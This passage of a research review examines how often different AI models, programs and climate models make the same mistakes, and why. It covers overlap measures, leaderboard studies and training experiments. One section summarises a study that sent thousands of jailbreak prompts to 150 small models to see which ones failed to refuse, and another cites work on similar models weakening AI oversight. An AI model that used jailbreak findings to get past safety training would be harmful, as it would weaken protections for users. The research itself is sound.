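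A majority vote of three lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very poor version, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the 387. The shared mistake was much harder to remove. The published counts are consistent with a single fault in 18 of the 48 versions. If so, 31% of all possible sets of three contain at least two versions with the fault, and their votes fail on the same 419 tests. A vote of all 48 would never have failed, because 27 of them were always right. But a developer who used any accepted version from OpenAI's Codex would have gained nothing from a vote, because none of those versions ever failed.

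Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming-contest problems that twelve models tried to solve in five languages. The models did not include the largest systems of the time. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Asking the models for unconventional solutions barely changed how often they failed together.

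Mixing models helped, but no combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone. Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs with different test results could fail for the same reason. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake. They tried to determine whether areas of a grid were connected from overall quantities, such as the grid's size, without checking its layout.

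### Climate models that share code

Research centres around the world run their climate models through the same simulations, in a series of comparisons known as CMIP, and scientists often report the average of the results. Nobody can yet check a projection for 2100, so researchers study dependence between the models by comparing how they reproduce the climate of the past.

Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, compared 24 models with observations of the twentieth century. They estimated that the 24 models contained about as much separate information as eight independent ones. Several centres had contributed more than one model, but this explained only part of the overlap, and they found similarities across the whole ensemble.

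Estimates of the effective number of independent models commonly start from a table of the correlations between every pair of models' errors. The table's eigenvalues, λ, show how the variation divides among uncorrelated patterns of error, and the effective number is (Σλ)² / Σλ². For 24 models with uncorrelated errors, every eigenvalue is 1 and the formula gives 24. For 24 identical models, one eigenvalue is 24, the rest are zero, and the formula gives 1.

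The eigenvalue formula measures a different quantity from n_eff, the effective number of votes. If every pair of models has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²). With 24 models and a correlation of 0.3, it gives about eight, while n_eff is only about three. Someone who reads "eight effective models" as eight independent votes would overestimate how much averaging helps.

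Studies of the models' ancestry help to explain the overlap. In *Climate Model Genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by their simulated temperature and rainfall patterns, without using information about who built them. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did successive versions of one model and models that shared an atmospheric component. In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) used the documented history of the code to sort 167 models into twelve main families.

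Some researchers now keep only one model from each centre or family, and others give similar models less weight. Knutti and colleagues (2017), in *A Climate Model Projection Weighting Scheme Accounting for Performance and Interdependence*, make the weight of model i proportional to

exp(−D_i² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−S_ij² / σ_S²)).

Here D_i is model i's distance from observations, S_ij is its distance from model j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how quickly the effects fade with distance. If a centre submits an exact copy of a model that otherwise resembles no other, the distance between the two is zero, the denominator rises from 1 to 2, and each copy gets half the weight, so the pair counts as one model.

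Brunner and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to 33 models in *Reduced Global Warming from CMIP6 Projections When Weighting Models by Performance and Independence*. Under very high emissions, the weighting lowered average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C. The drop occurred mainly because some models with high warming had matched past observations poorly, so it is weak evidence about the effect of removing duplicates.

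The review *Model Dependence in Multi-Model Climate Ensembles* (Abramowitz et al., 2019) recommends testing any weighting scheme on data that weren't used to set the weights. One such test treats a single model as if it were the real climate and checks how well the weighted average of the others predicts it. The test is too easy if the ensemble still includes a closely related model, and it can't detect an error that all the models share.

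If all the projections err in the same direction, weighting can't remove the error, because a weighted average lies between the lowest and the highest projection. The climate centres had openly exchanged ideas and code, while the students in Virginia and California had worked without any contact. Errors coincided in both groups, so using separate teams doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

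## How often do different models make the same mistake?

Public leaderboards record every answer that hundreds of language models give to the same questions. Researchers can look for shared mistakes in these existing records, whereas Knight and Leveson had to commission 27 programs. Deciding what to count is harder, because similar-sounding measures of overlap can rank the same models in opposite ways.

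### Four measures of overlap

Since good models agree mostly by being right, researchers use four measures that try to isolate the mistakes.

*Agreement when both are wrong* is the share of questions that both models missed on which they chose the same wrong answer. If a question has k options and the models pick wrong ones at random, they agree with probability 1/(k − 1), so the chance level is one third for four options and one ninth for ten. The measure ignores how often both models are wrong, and its chance level assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. If two models can both rule out the same seven of nine wrong options and pick randomly between the other two, they agree half the time when both are wrong, rather than one ninth of the time.

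The *correlation of right-or-wrong records* is the ρ in the formula for the effective number of votes. It shows whether models miss the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answers. This matters because the correct answer can still win a plurality vote when the wrong answers differ.

*CAPA*, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, does separate different wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define it as

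CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that two models agree if each draws its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The chance level, c_exp, is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, and every question has k options, then

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1).

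A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. Using probabilities matters when models only slightly prefer one option. If one model favors the first of two options by 51 to 49 and another favors the second by the same margin, the models hardly differ, although their top answers disagree. CAPA still counts agreement on right answers together with agreement on wrong ones, and assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

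*The all-wrong rate, β*, is the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. It applies to any number of models, and a method that chooses among their answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. It doesn't measure whether the wrong answers match. Adding a model can only lower β or leave it unchanged, so values from pools of different sizes are hard to compare.

Two hypothetical pairs of models show how much the measures can differ. Each model answers 70% of the same four-option questions correctly. The models in pair A miss exactly the same questions but never give the same wrong answer. The models in pair B miss fewer questions together, but whenever both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

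| | Independent models | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong (β for the pair) | 9% | 30% | 15% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Correlation of right-or-wrong records | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

CAPA gives both pairs the same score, but picking the correct answer whenever either model gives it would score 70% with pair A and 85% with pair B. In a larger ensemble, though, wrong votes like pair A's would be split among different answers, while wrong votes like pair B's would go to the same one.

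### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. It also uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard that includes closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The questions cover school and university subjects, from economics to computer science.

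When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 12.7%, since most of the questions have ten options. On HELM, where every question has four options, models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement exceeded chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

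Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. Two Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed, which is unsurprising because one was built on relatives of the other, with the ability to handle images added. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Someone who chose those two for an ensemble because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

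To find out which pairs overlap most, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic adds to agreement when the others stay the same. The first row below gives the estimated agreement for two models of average accuracy with none of the listed links, and the other rows give the additions:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models of average accuracy | 0.40 | 0.60 |
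| Same company | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Same base architecture | +0.08 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +0.05 | +0.14 |

Shared base models account for little of the high average, even though many of the 349 models are modified versions of the same few. Unrelated models still give the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both get wrong. On HELM, accuracy matters far more than a shared developer. These characteristics explain 34% of the variation in agreement between pairs on the first leaderboard and 61% on the second.

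Among more recent models, too, errors are only slightly more correlated within a family than between families. Chen tested 15 models from nine families in 2026. On a mixture of easier tests, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers who rank applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so this measures how far the models' rankings agree rather than how often they make the same mistake.

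### Do better models overlap more?

Accuracy raised agreement on both leaderboards, and Goel and colleagues found the same pattern with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores on two sets of questions and within individual subjects. The trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions. Using Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, did not appear to be an easy way to avoid this similarity.

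The two studies agree, but they share some of their data, and neither follows models over time. Both compare stronger and weaker models that were available by early 2025, so predicting that the overlap in errors will keep growing is an extrapolation.

Part of the trend may also come from the chance levels of agreement. A stronger model can rule out the absurd options, so its remaining mistakes fall on the few plausible ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct and that better models may prefer them. Two strong models could then give the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts without sharing any particular misconception. The cause makes no difference to a vote, because the wrong votes gather on one option either way. But the cause, and the objection that some questions are harder than others, both matter to anyone hoping to remove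 the overlap.

### Questions that every model misses

Chen's β of 5.2%, from June 2026, is based on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 330 problems from the mathematics test MATH-500 that every model answered, 17 were answered wrongly by all 67. Because there were only 17 such problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

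Chen then used the pairwise correlations alone to predict how often all 67 models would fail on the same question. Chen assumed that each model has a hidden score on every question, that the scores follow a bell curve, and that a model errs when its score falls below a cut-off. The hidden scores must correlate at 0.78 on average to reproduce how often pairs of models fail together, which implies that all 67 models fail on 2.1% of questions. Using each of the 2,211 pairwise correlations separately, instead of their average, gives 2.3%. The real rate was more than twice as high.

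With the correlation between the models' hidden scores, there is no gap for two models, and the gap grows to about 2.5 times for all 67. The ordinary correlation of right-or-wrong records was only 0.53, because reducing hidden scores to two values weakens the correlation. Putting 0.53 into the same formula, as Chen mistakenly did in an earlier version of the analysis, predicts a β of 0.16% and exaggerates the gap to 32 times.

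This pattern suggests that every model fails the same small block of questions, which pairwise figures cannot show. But errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because they cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Grading software can also distort the results. Chen had to regrade all the answers because the first version of the software misread long ones, which shifted one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. The pool also excluded models that reason at length before they answer, and its best model scored only 83.6%. Adding stronger reasoning models could lower β but not raise it.

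The share of questions that every model got wrong was similar on two other open-ended tests. On a harder set of mathematics problems, all 67 models missed the same 13 of 298 questions, or 4.4%. On programming-contest problems, all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63, or 7.9%.

### A limit on the gain from a graded sample

A developer can use β to decide whether an ensemble is worth building. The developer gives a sample of questions to all the models, grades the answers and counts the questions that every model missed. A standard confidence interval for a proportion then supplies a lower limit, β_low, for the true rate. With β_low in place of β, the most that a vote can gain over the best single model is, at that level of confidence,

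(1 − β_low) − (accuracy of the best model).

The same limit applies to a router, a program that sends each question to the model it expects to answer best.

In Chen's easier tests, 15 models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, so the observed β was 3.3%, with a lower limit of 1.9%. The best model was right 92.3% of the time. A vote or router could therefore add at most 98.1 − 92.3 = 5.8 percentage points. If that gain is worth less than the cost of running the extra models, the developer can decide against combining them. A stricter calculation would also allow for uncertainty in the best model's accuracy. On MATH-500, the same method gives a limit of 97.0 − 83.6 = 13.4 points, which is too high to rule out much.

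The limit is useful only for ruling out ensembles that aren't worth building. Chen tried four routers on the easier tests. The best router scored 90.6% on questions held back from its training, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, a difference small enough to be chance. Another router, the language model GPT-5-mini, read each question along with a description of every model's strengths and chose the same model every time.

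### Why the answer format changes β

GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. For each of the 130 multiple-choice questions that Chen could compare, at least one of 52 models was right, so the observed β (the share of questions that every model got wrong) was zero. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers, which a panel of five models graded. Every model gave a usable answer to 79 of the questions, and all 18 were wrong on ten of those, a β of 12.7%.

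Lucky guesses explain much of this. If 18 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. For 52 models, it is less than one in a million. An open question offers almost no chance of a lucky guess. A β near zero on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that any model knew the answers. A majority vote can still be wrong, since one lucky guess is not a majority. Options can also help a model recognise an answer it could not have produced. Average accuracy among the 11 models tested on both versions fell from 66% with the options to 51% without them.

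The size of the jump in β is less certain than its direction. Part of the jump may come from the smaller pool, because 18 models are more likely to fail together than 52. β also depends on the grading. It rises to 24.1% if all the judges must accept an answer for it to count as right, and falls to 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough. Questions were dropped when some model gave no usable answer, and these were harder than average, so the full set might have produced a higher β.

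### Law, forecasts and share prices

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes the vote's poor performance to shared errors. These clearly played a part, because the models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 independent models with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. However, every model had an equal vote, including the weakest, which scored only 57.7%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model to trust.

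The 98.4% is also no higher than chance. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore can't establish that the models collectively had the legal knowledge and failed only because of the voting rule.

Some of the shared failures came from flaws in the test. Of the five questions that every model missed, one required a document that the models never received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed point of doctrine. The correct answers to the other two were "both" and "none", but the models tended to choose a specific option instead.

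In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

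The models might have seen some outcomes during training. When Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three had been extremely confident and right, the average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

A larger problem is that every model's error is measured against the same outcome, so errors can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose that half of the questions end in yes, and that two forecasters choose their probabilities at random, independently of each other and the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the errors correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, although the forecasters share no misconception. Correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 therefore do not show that the models work as what Spiro calls "a single oracle with noise". The direction of the errors is better evidence of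 a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and no average of their forecasts would remove that bias.

The largest overlap in errors comes from predicting share prices. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded live daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026. A "buy" was right if the price was higher about a month later, and a "sell" if it was lower. In the 177 cases where all three models made a call and the result was known, their errors correlated at 0.96. At that correlation, three models are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as the average model. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time.

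In calm markets, 97.0% of these calls were unanimous buys, as were 95.6% after a fall. Models that always say "buy" are right and wrong together because the same price decides all three results. The correlation of 0.96 follows from the models' shared reluctance to say "sell". The sample may also hide some disagreement. DeepSeek said "sell" in 27.5% of all its calls, but Zhang left out "hold" recommendations, which excludes cases where DeepSeek said "sell" and another model said "hold". And since technology shares tend to rise and fall together, the 177 results amount to far fewer than 177 independent tests.

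### When a vote beats its best member

The best member is a demanding standard, because researchers usually identify it after seeing the results. Some votes have still beaten it. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, the vote on 1,761 speakers at council meetings was one percentage point more accurate than the best of its three versions. If the two were equally accurate, a gap of that size would arise about one time in ten. The vote's lead over the other two versions was too large to attribute to chance.

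Chen examined all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored 2 percentage points below the group's best member on the easier tests and 10 points below on the harder one. Equal votes let two weaker models overrule a stronger one.

The result changed when Chen used six models of similar quality, with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. Combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. The mixed group did better in all 60 random splits of the data, by 1 to 5 points. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model. On MATH-500, where the correlation between models was 0.59, the mixed group's lead shrank to 2 points and could have been due to chance.

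## Why do models make the same mistakes?

Models can make the same mistakes because they share a bias, or because some questions are hard for all of them. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured overlap in errors comes from shared bias, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a hard question.

### Shared bias or hard questions?

To claim that models agree too much, a researcher needs a baseline for how often independent models would agree. The leaderboard studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues used baselines that treat all questions as equally hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) examined what happens when the baseline accounts for some questions being harder than others.

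Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It gives each model j a skill s, and gives each item i one number, d, for how easy it is and another, a, for how much skill matters. The probability that the model gets the item right is

P(right) = Φ(aᵢ sⱼ + dᵢ).

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and −1 into 16%. Jo and colleagues fitted the skill and difficulty values to the leaderboard answers, then subtracted each predicted probability from the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) to get a remainder. If two models' remainders still rise and fall together, the models agree more than skill and difficulty can explain.

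When the baseline did not account for question difficulty, the models looked strongly correlated. When it did, the correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. Taken at face value, this means that much of the apparent bias came from mixing easy and hard questions.

However, the method judges a question's difficulty by how many models in the pool missed it. If every model has the same misconception, the method counts the affected questions as hard and detects little excess correlation. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation. As they added other companies' models to the pool, correlations appeared among the OpenAI models, although those models' answers hadn't changed. The same happened with 40 random forests, a simpler kind of prediction program, which estimated whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The forests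 looked independent until the researchers added other kinds of program for comparison.

The analysis makes this problem worse by treating each option in a multiple-choice question as a separate item. A model gets a wrong option "right" by not choosing it. If most models choose the same wrong option, that option counts as a hard item, so item difficulty in the baseline can account for even this agreement.

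Jo and colleagues prove that a baseline with enough hidden question types can explain away any dependence between models' results. With m models, each question produces one of 2ᵐ patterns of right and wrong answers. The proof assigns each question a type that matches its pattern, so the type determines every model's result. Once the type is known, one model's result gives no further information about another's. For example, if three models all fail on the same 10% of questions and all succeed on the rest, two types are enough, one for each group of questions.

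No baseline is therefore neutral, and researchers have to decide beforehand what it may explain. Eckhardt and Lee's model is among the most permissive, because it attributes every joint failure to differences in the item error rate θ(x), whatever causes those differences.

Jo and colleagues also let the models differ in two skills instead of one. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models then formed two clusters, which corresponded more closely to who had built the models, and how, than to subjects such as mathematics or reading. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models share some structure beyond difficulty. On HELM, a single skill described the models well. That could mean that the models are independent, or too similar for the method to detect what they share.

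Kohli measured each item's difficulty without using the models, by how much the 100 human annotators disagreed on it. If the nine models had made their errors independently at each of three levels of difficulty, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72% of the time. By Kohli's estimate, difficulty explains only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which removes every link between the models except difficulty. The average correlation between models then fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

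Both results can be true because some questions are hard for models but easy for people. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better. Nearly everyone would answer 1. Kohli's method would class such a question as easy and count the models' joint failure as excess correlation, whereas Jo and colleagues' method would class it as hard and treat the joint failure as expected.

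Human disagreement is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. It mainly shows that a question is ambiguous, but an obscure question can be hard for everyone and still have one clear answer. Ambiguity doesn't explain most of Kohli's result, however. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

If most models in an ensemble give the same wrong answer, the vote returns it, whether the error is attributed to a hard question or to biased models. But the remedy depends on the cause. Models that lack a fact need a source that contains it. If several models inherited a mistake from one base model, models with a different origin may outvote them. If the models tend to choose option A when unsure, changing the order of the options may help.

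### Faulty answer keys

Sometimes models appear to make the same mistake because the answer key is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions and every model answers those questions correctly, so the grader marks every model wrong. On the other 95%, each model errs independently 5% of the time. The models share no misconception, but their recorded errors correlate at 0.49.

In this example, better models' mistakes appear to overlap more. If the models' real error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the correlation rises to 0.83, because errors in the answer key then make up most of the recorded mistakes. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and overlap on the leaderboards. Unlike the other explanations, this one implies that the vote is right on the disputed questions, so the models need no correction.

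When all nine of Kohli's models were wrong about how two sentences relate, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", although this was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. Random mistakes in the answer key would not usually favour one label, so the models seem to share a tendency to see contradictions. This may be because they understand the word differently from the annotators, rather than because they reason badly.

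### Agreement when there is no right answer

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models a task with no difficulty and no correct answers. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each string to several models and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Several pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pattern was similar whether the models answered with as little randomness as possible or with more.

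The score, Cohen's kappa, adjusts for how often each model picks each letter. If two models each chose C 80% of the time regardless of the string, they would agree about 65% of the time, but their kappa would be zero. A positive score means the same strings tend to lead both models to the same letters. Both models might, for example, favour a letter that appears in the string.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the models share inductive biases, meaning built-in tendencies to generalise in certain ways, and they point to similar architectures. The test rules out shared factual knowledge as the only source of agreement, but it can't separate the effect of architecture from habits learned from similar training text. It also doesn't show how much these habits matter on real questions, where the content usually gives a model much better reasons to choose an option.

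A preference for certain letters can also distort results on real questions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models from ten families. Each model answered every question four times, with the options moved to different letters. If the models had failed because they lacked knowledge, the same questions should have stayed hard whichever letter the correct option had.

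Ali looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what skill and difficulty predict. The largest such pattern followed the letter of the correct answer. When the correct answer to a question moved from B to C, models' results on it began to resemble their results on questions whose answer had originally been C. Across the three new arrangements of the answer options, the pattern correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with the letter and at −0.06 to 0.16 with the question itself.

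One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, accounted for much of this. It chose A for 81% of the questions in their original order, and did worse than random guessing when the correct answer was in any other position. Without it, the largest pattern shrank enough for skill and guessing to explain it, although a weaker pattern remained. Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four arrangements. A model that guesses with a fixed preference passes this test at most once in 256 questions. The remaining overlap was barely detectable and came mostly from two pairs of near-duplicates, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Ali did not test why these pairs fail together.

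This experiment shows that letter preference can create overlap that looks like missing knowledge, but not that the preference matters as much in stronger models. When Kohli reversed the order of the labels in the instructions, the nine models' effective number of votes fell only from 2.18 to 2.15, so a preference for an early or late option can't explain much of their overlap. Since Ali's baseline also estimates difficulty from the models, it may have counted mistakes that all 24 shared as difficulty.

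### Experiments with base models and training data

Comparing companies' finished models rarely reveals why they make the same mistakes, because the models differ in data, architecture and training all at once. To isolate a cause, researchers have to train models themselves and change one thing at a time, which they can afford to do only with small models. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of text, and in post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

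Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 models with a billion parameters each. The models came from 25 collections of pretraining text, with three pretraining runs per collection. The three runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the text. Each run then went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. Chang and colleagues sent every model 3,212 jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into complying with a harmful request, and measured how often it failed to refuse each one. They then correlated these rates between models:

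| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Same pretraining text, different run | 0.811 |
| Different text and different run | 0.779 |

Copies of one run failed on nearly the same prompts in all 25 collections. The choice of text affected how often a model failed overall but had surprisingly little effect on which prompts it failed on. These results are strong experimental evidence that a shared base model produces shared failures.

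Some prompts are stronger than others, which raises all three correlations. For about 1,200 prompts, Chang and colleagues could subtract the average strength of the trick and of the harmful request. The gap in correlation between copies of one run and separate runs on the same text then grew from 0.21 to 0.53. Shared origin therefore looked more important here after they adjusted for prompt strength.

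Models trained with the same seed can still fail differently. Chang and colleagues repeated one of the pretraining runs twice with its original text and seed, but on different hardware. The new models matched the original, and each other, barely more than runs with different seeds did. Separate runs can still look alike on average. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) carried out 45 new pretraining runs of small models and found that training followed much the same course whatever the seed.

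Training text may still matter, even though changing it had only a small effect. Models trained on different text in different runs still correlated at 0.779, but they had the same architecture and safety training, and different collections can contain much of the same web text, filtered differently. The study also measured failures to refuse, which may behave differently from wrong answers.

An older experiment with image classifiers suggests that larger differences in data matter more. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared pairs of models with similar accuracy and counted the images that only one model in each pair classified correctly. This number rose as the models' training became less alike. It was lowest for models that differed only in their starting values, higher for those that differed in training settings, architecture or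 training objective, and highest for those trained on different data. Combining a standard classifier with 76.5% accuracy and a very differently trained one with 75.5% raised accuracy to 83.4%. The pairs that differed most usually had both different data and a different objective, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether pretraining or post-training has more influence on a model's biases. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two sets of instructions with example answers, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it.

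The resulting models resembled others with the same base model more than others with the same instruction data. Grouping them by base model scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no real grouping. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped considerably. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained. The two base models in the main experiment also differ in architecture, so the result shows the influence of the whole base model, not just its training text.

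### What models learn from other models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This can give models from different companies a common ancestor even if they share no code or pretraining text.

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) gives experimental evidence that a student model can acquire its teacher's weaknesses. The researchers trained the same two small Qwen models separately on solutions from three teachers, then measured how well each student recovered after reading a misleading line of reasoning. Students of the teacher that was worst at recovering also recovered less well than the other students, despite similar scores on ordinary tests. The training solutions were all correct, so a developer who removes every wrong answer from the teacher's output may still pass on a weakness.

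Errors do not always transfer quickly. *ErrOPD* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's assessment of them. The experiments used teachers trained to make errors. A rare error could take a long time to reach the student, and reached it only in some training runs. But it could transfer at once if it affected a decision the student made often.

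*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that student models can pick up a teacher's overconfidence, but they also make mistakes that their teachers don't. When teachers received the beginnings of their students' failed answers, they still reached the right result 89% to 95% of the time, so these failures came from distillation rather than from gaps in the teachers' knowledge.

Distillation can cause models to share errors, but it is unclear how much it contributes to the shared errors of commercial models, because developers seldom publish everything they train on.

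### Causes inferred from the results

The most common explanation for why models from different companies make the same mistakes is that their training text overlaps. This is plausible because most developers collect much of the same public web, but the direct evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that shared base models cause shared mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why gaps in the text lead to errors, even if everything in it is true. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. A model that rarely wrote falsehoods would have to give true statements higher probabilities than false ones, so a user could sort statements by their probability. If the training text offers no way to sort them, the model must sometimes write false ones. In the simplest version, the bound is

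error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The sorting error rate comes from a test with equal numbers of true statements and randomly chosen false ones. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and is usually small after pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

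Two models that learn from text with the same gaps should fail on many of the same questions. But the gaps don't explain why the models would give the same wrong answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. DeepSeek-V3 also gave three different wrong dates in three attempts to state Kalai's birthday. For wrong answers to match, something has to steer the models towards the same one, such as a misconception repeated on many web pages or a short list of options with only one plausible wrong answer.

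*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares what four companies' models state about 300 writing systems with a single set of reference figures. The models overstated and understated the same features, and their deviations from the reference figures correlated at 0.94 on average. The paper attributes this to the text that the whole field trains on, but nobody varied the text to test this explanation. Mistakes in the reference figures would also make the models look more alike, because all the deviations are measured against them.

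Spiro suggests that the models' forecasting errors come partly from human biases they learned from their training text. Across five subject areas, such as technology and health, human forecasters' average errors before ChatGPT appeared correlated at 0.87 with the models' later errors. Five areas are too few to establish that explanation, and the correlation narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Part of the correlation may also arise only because people and models forecast the same events.

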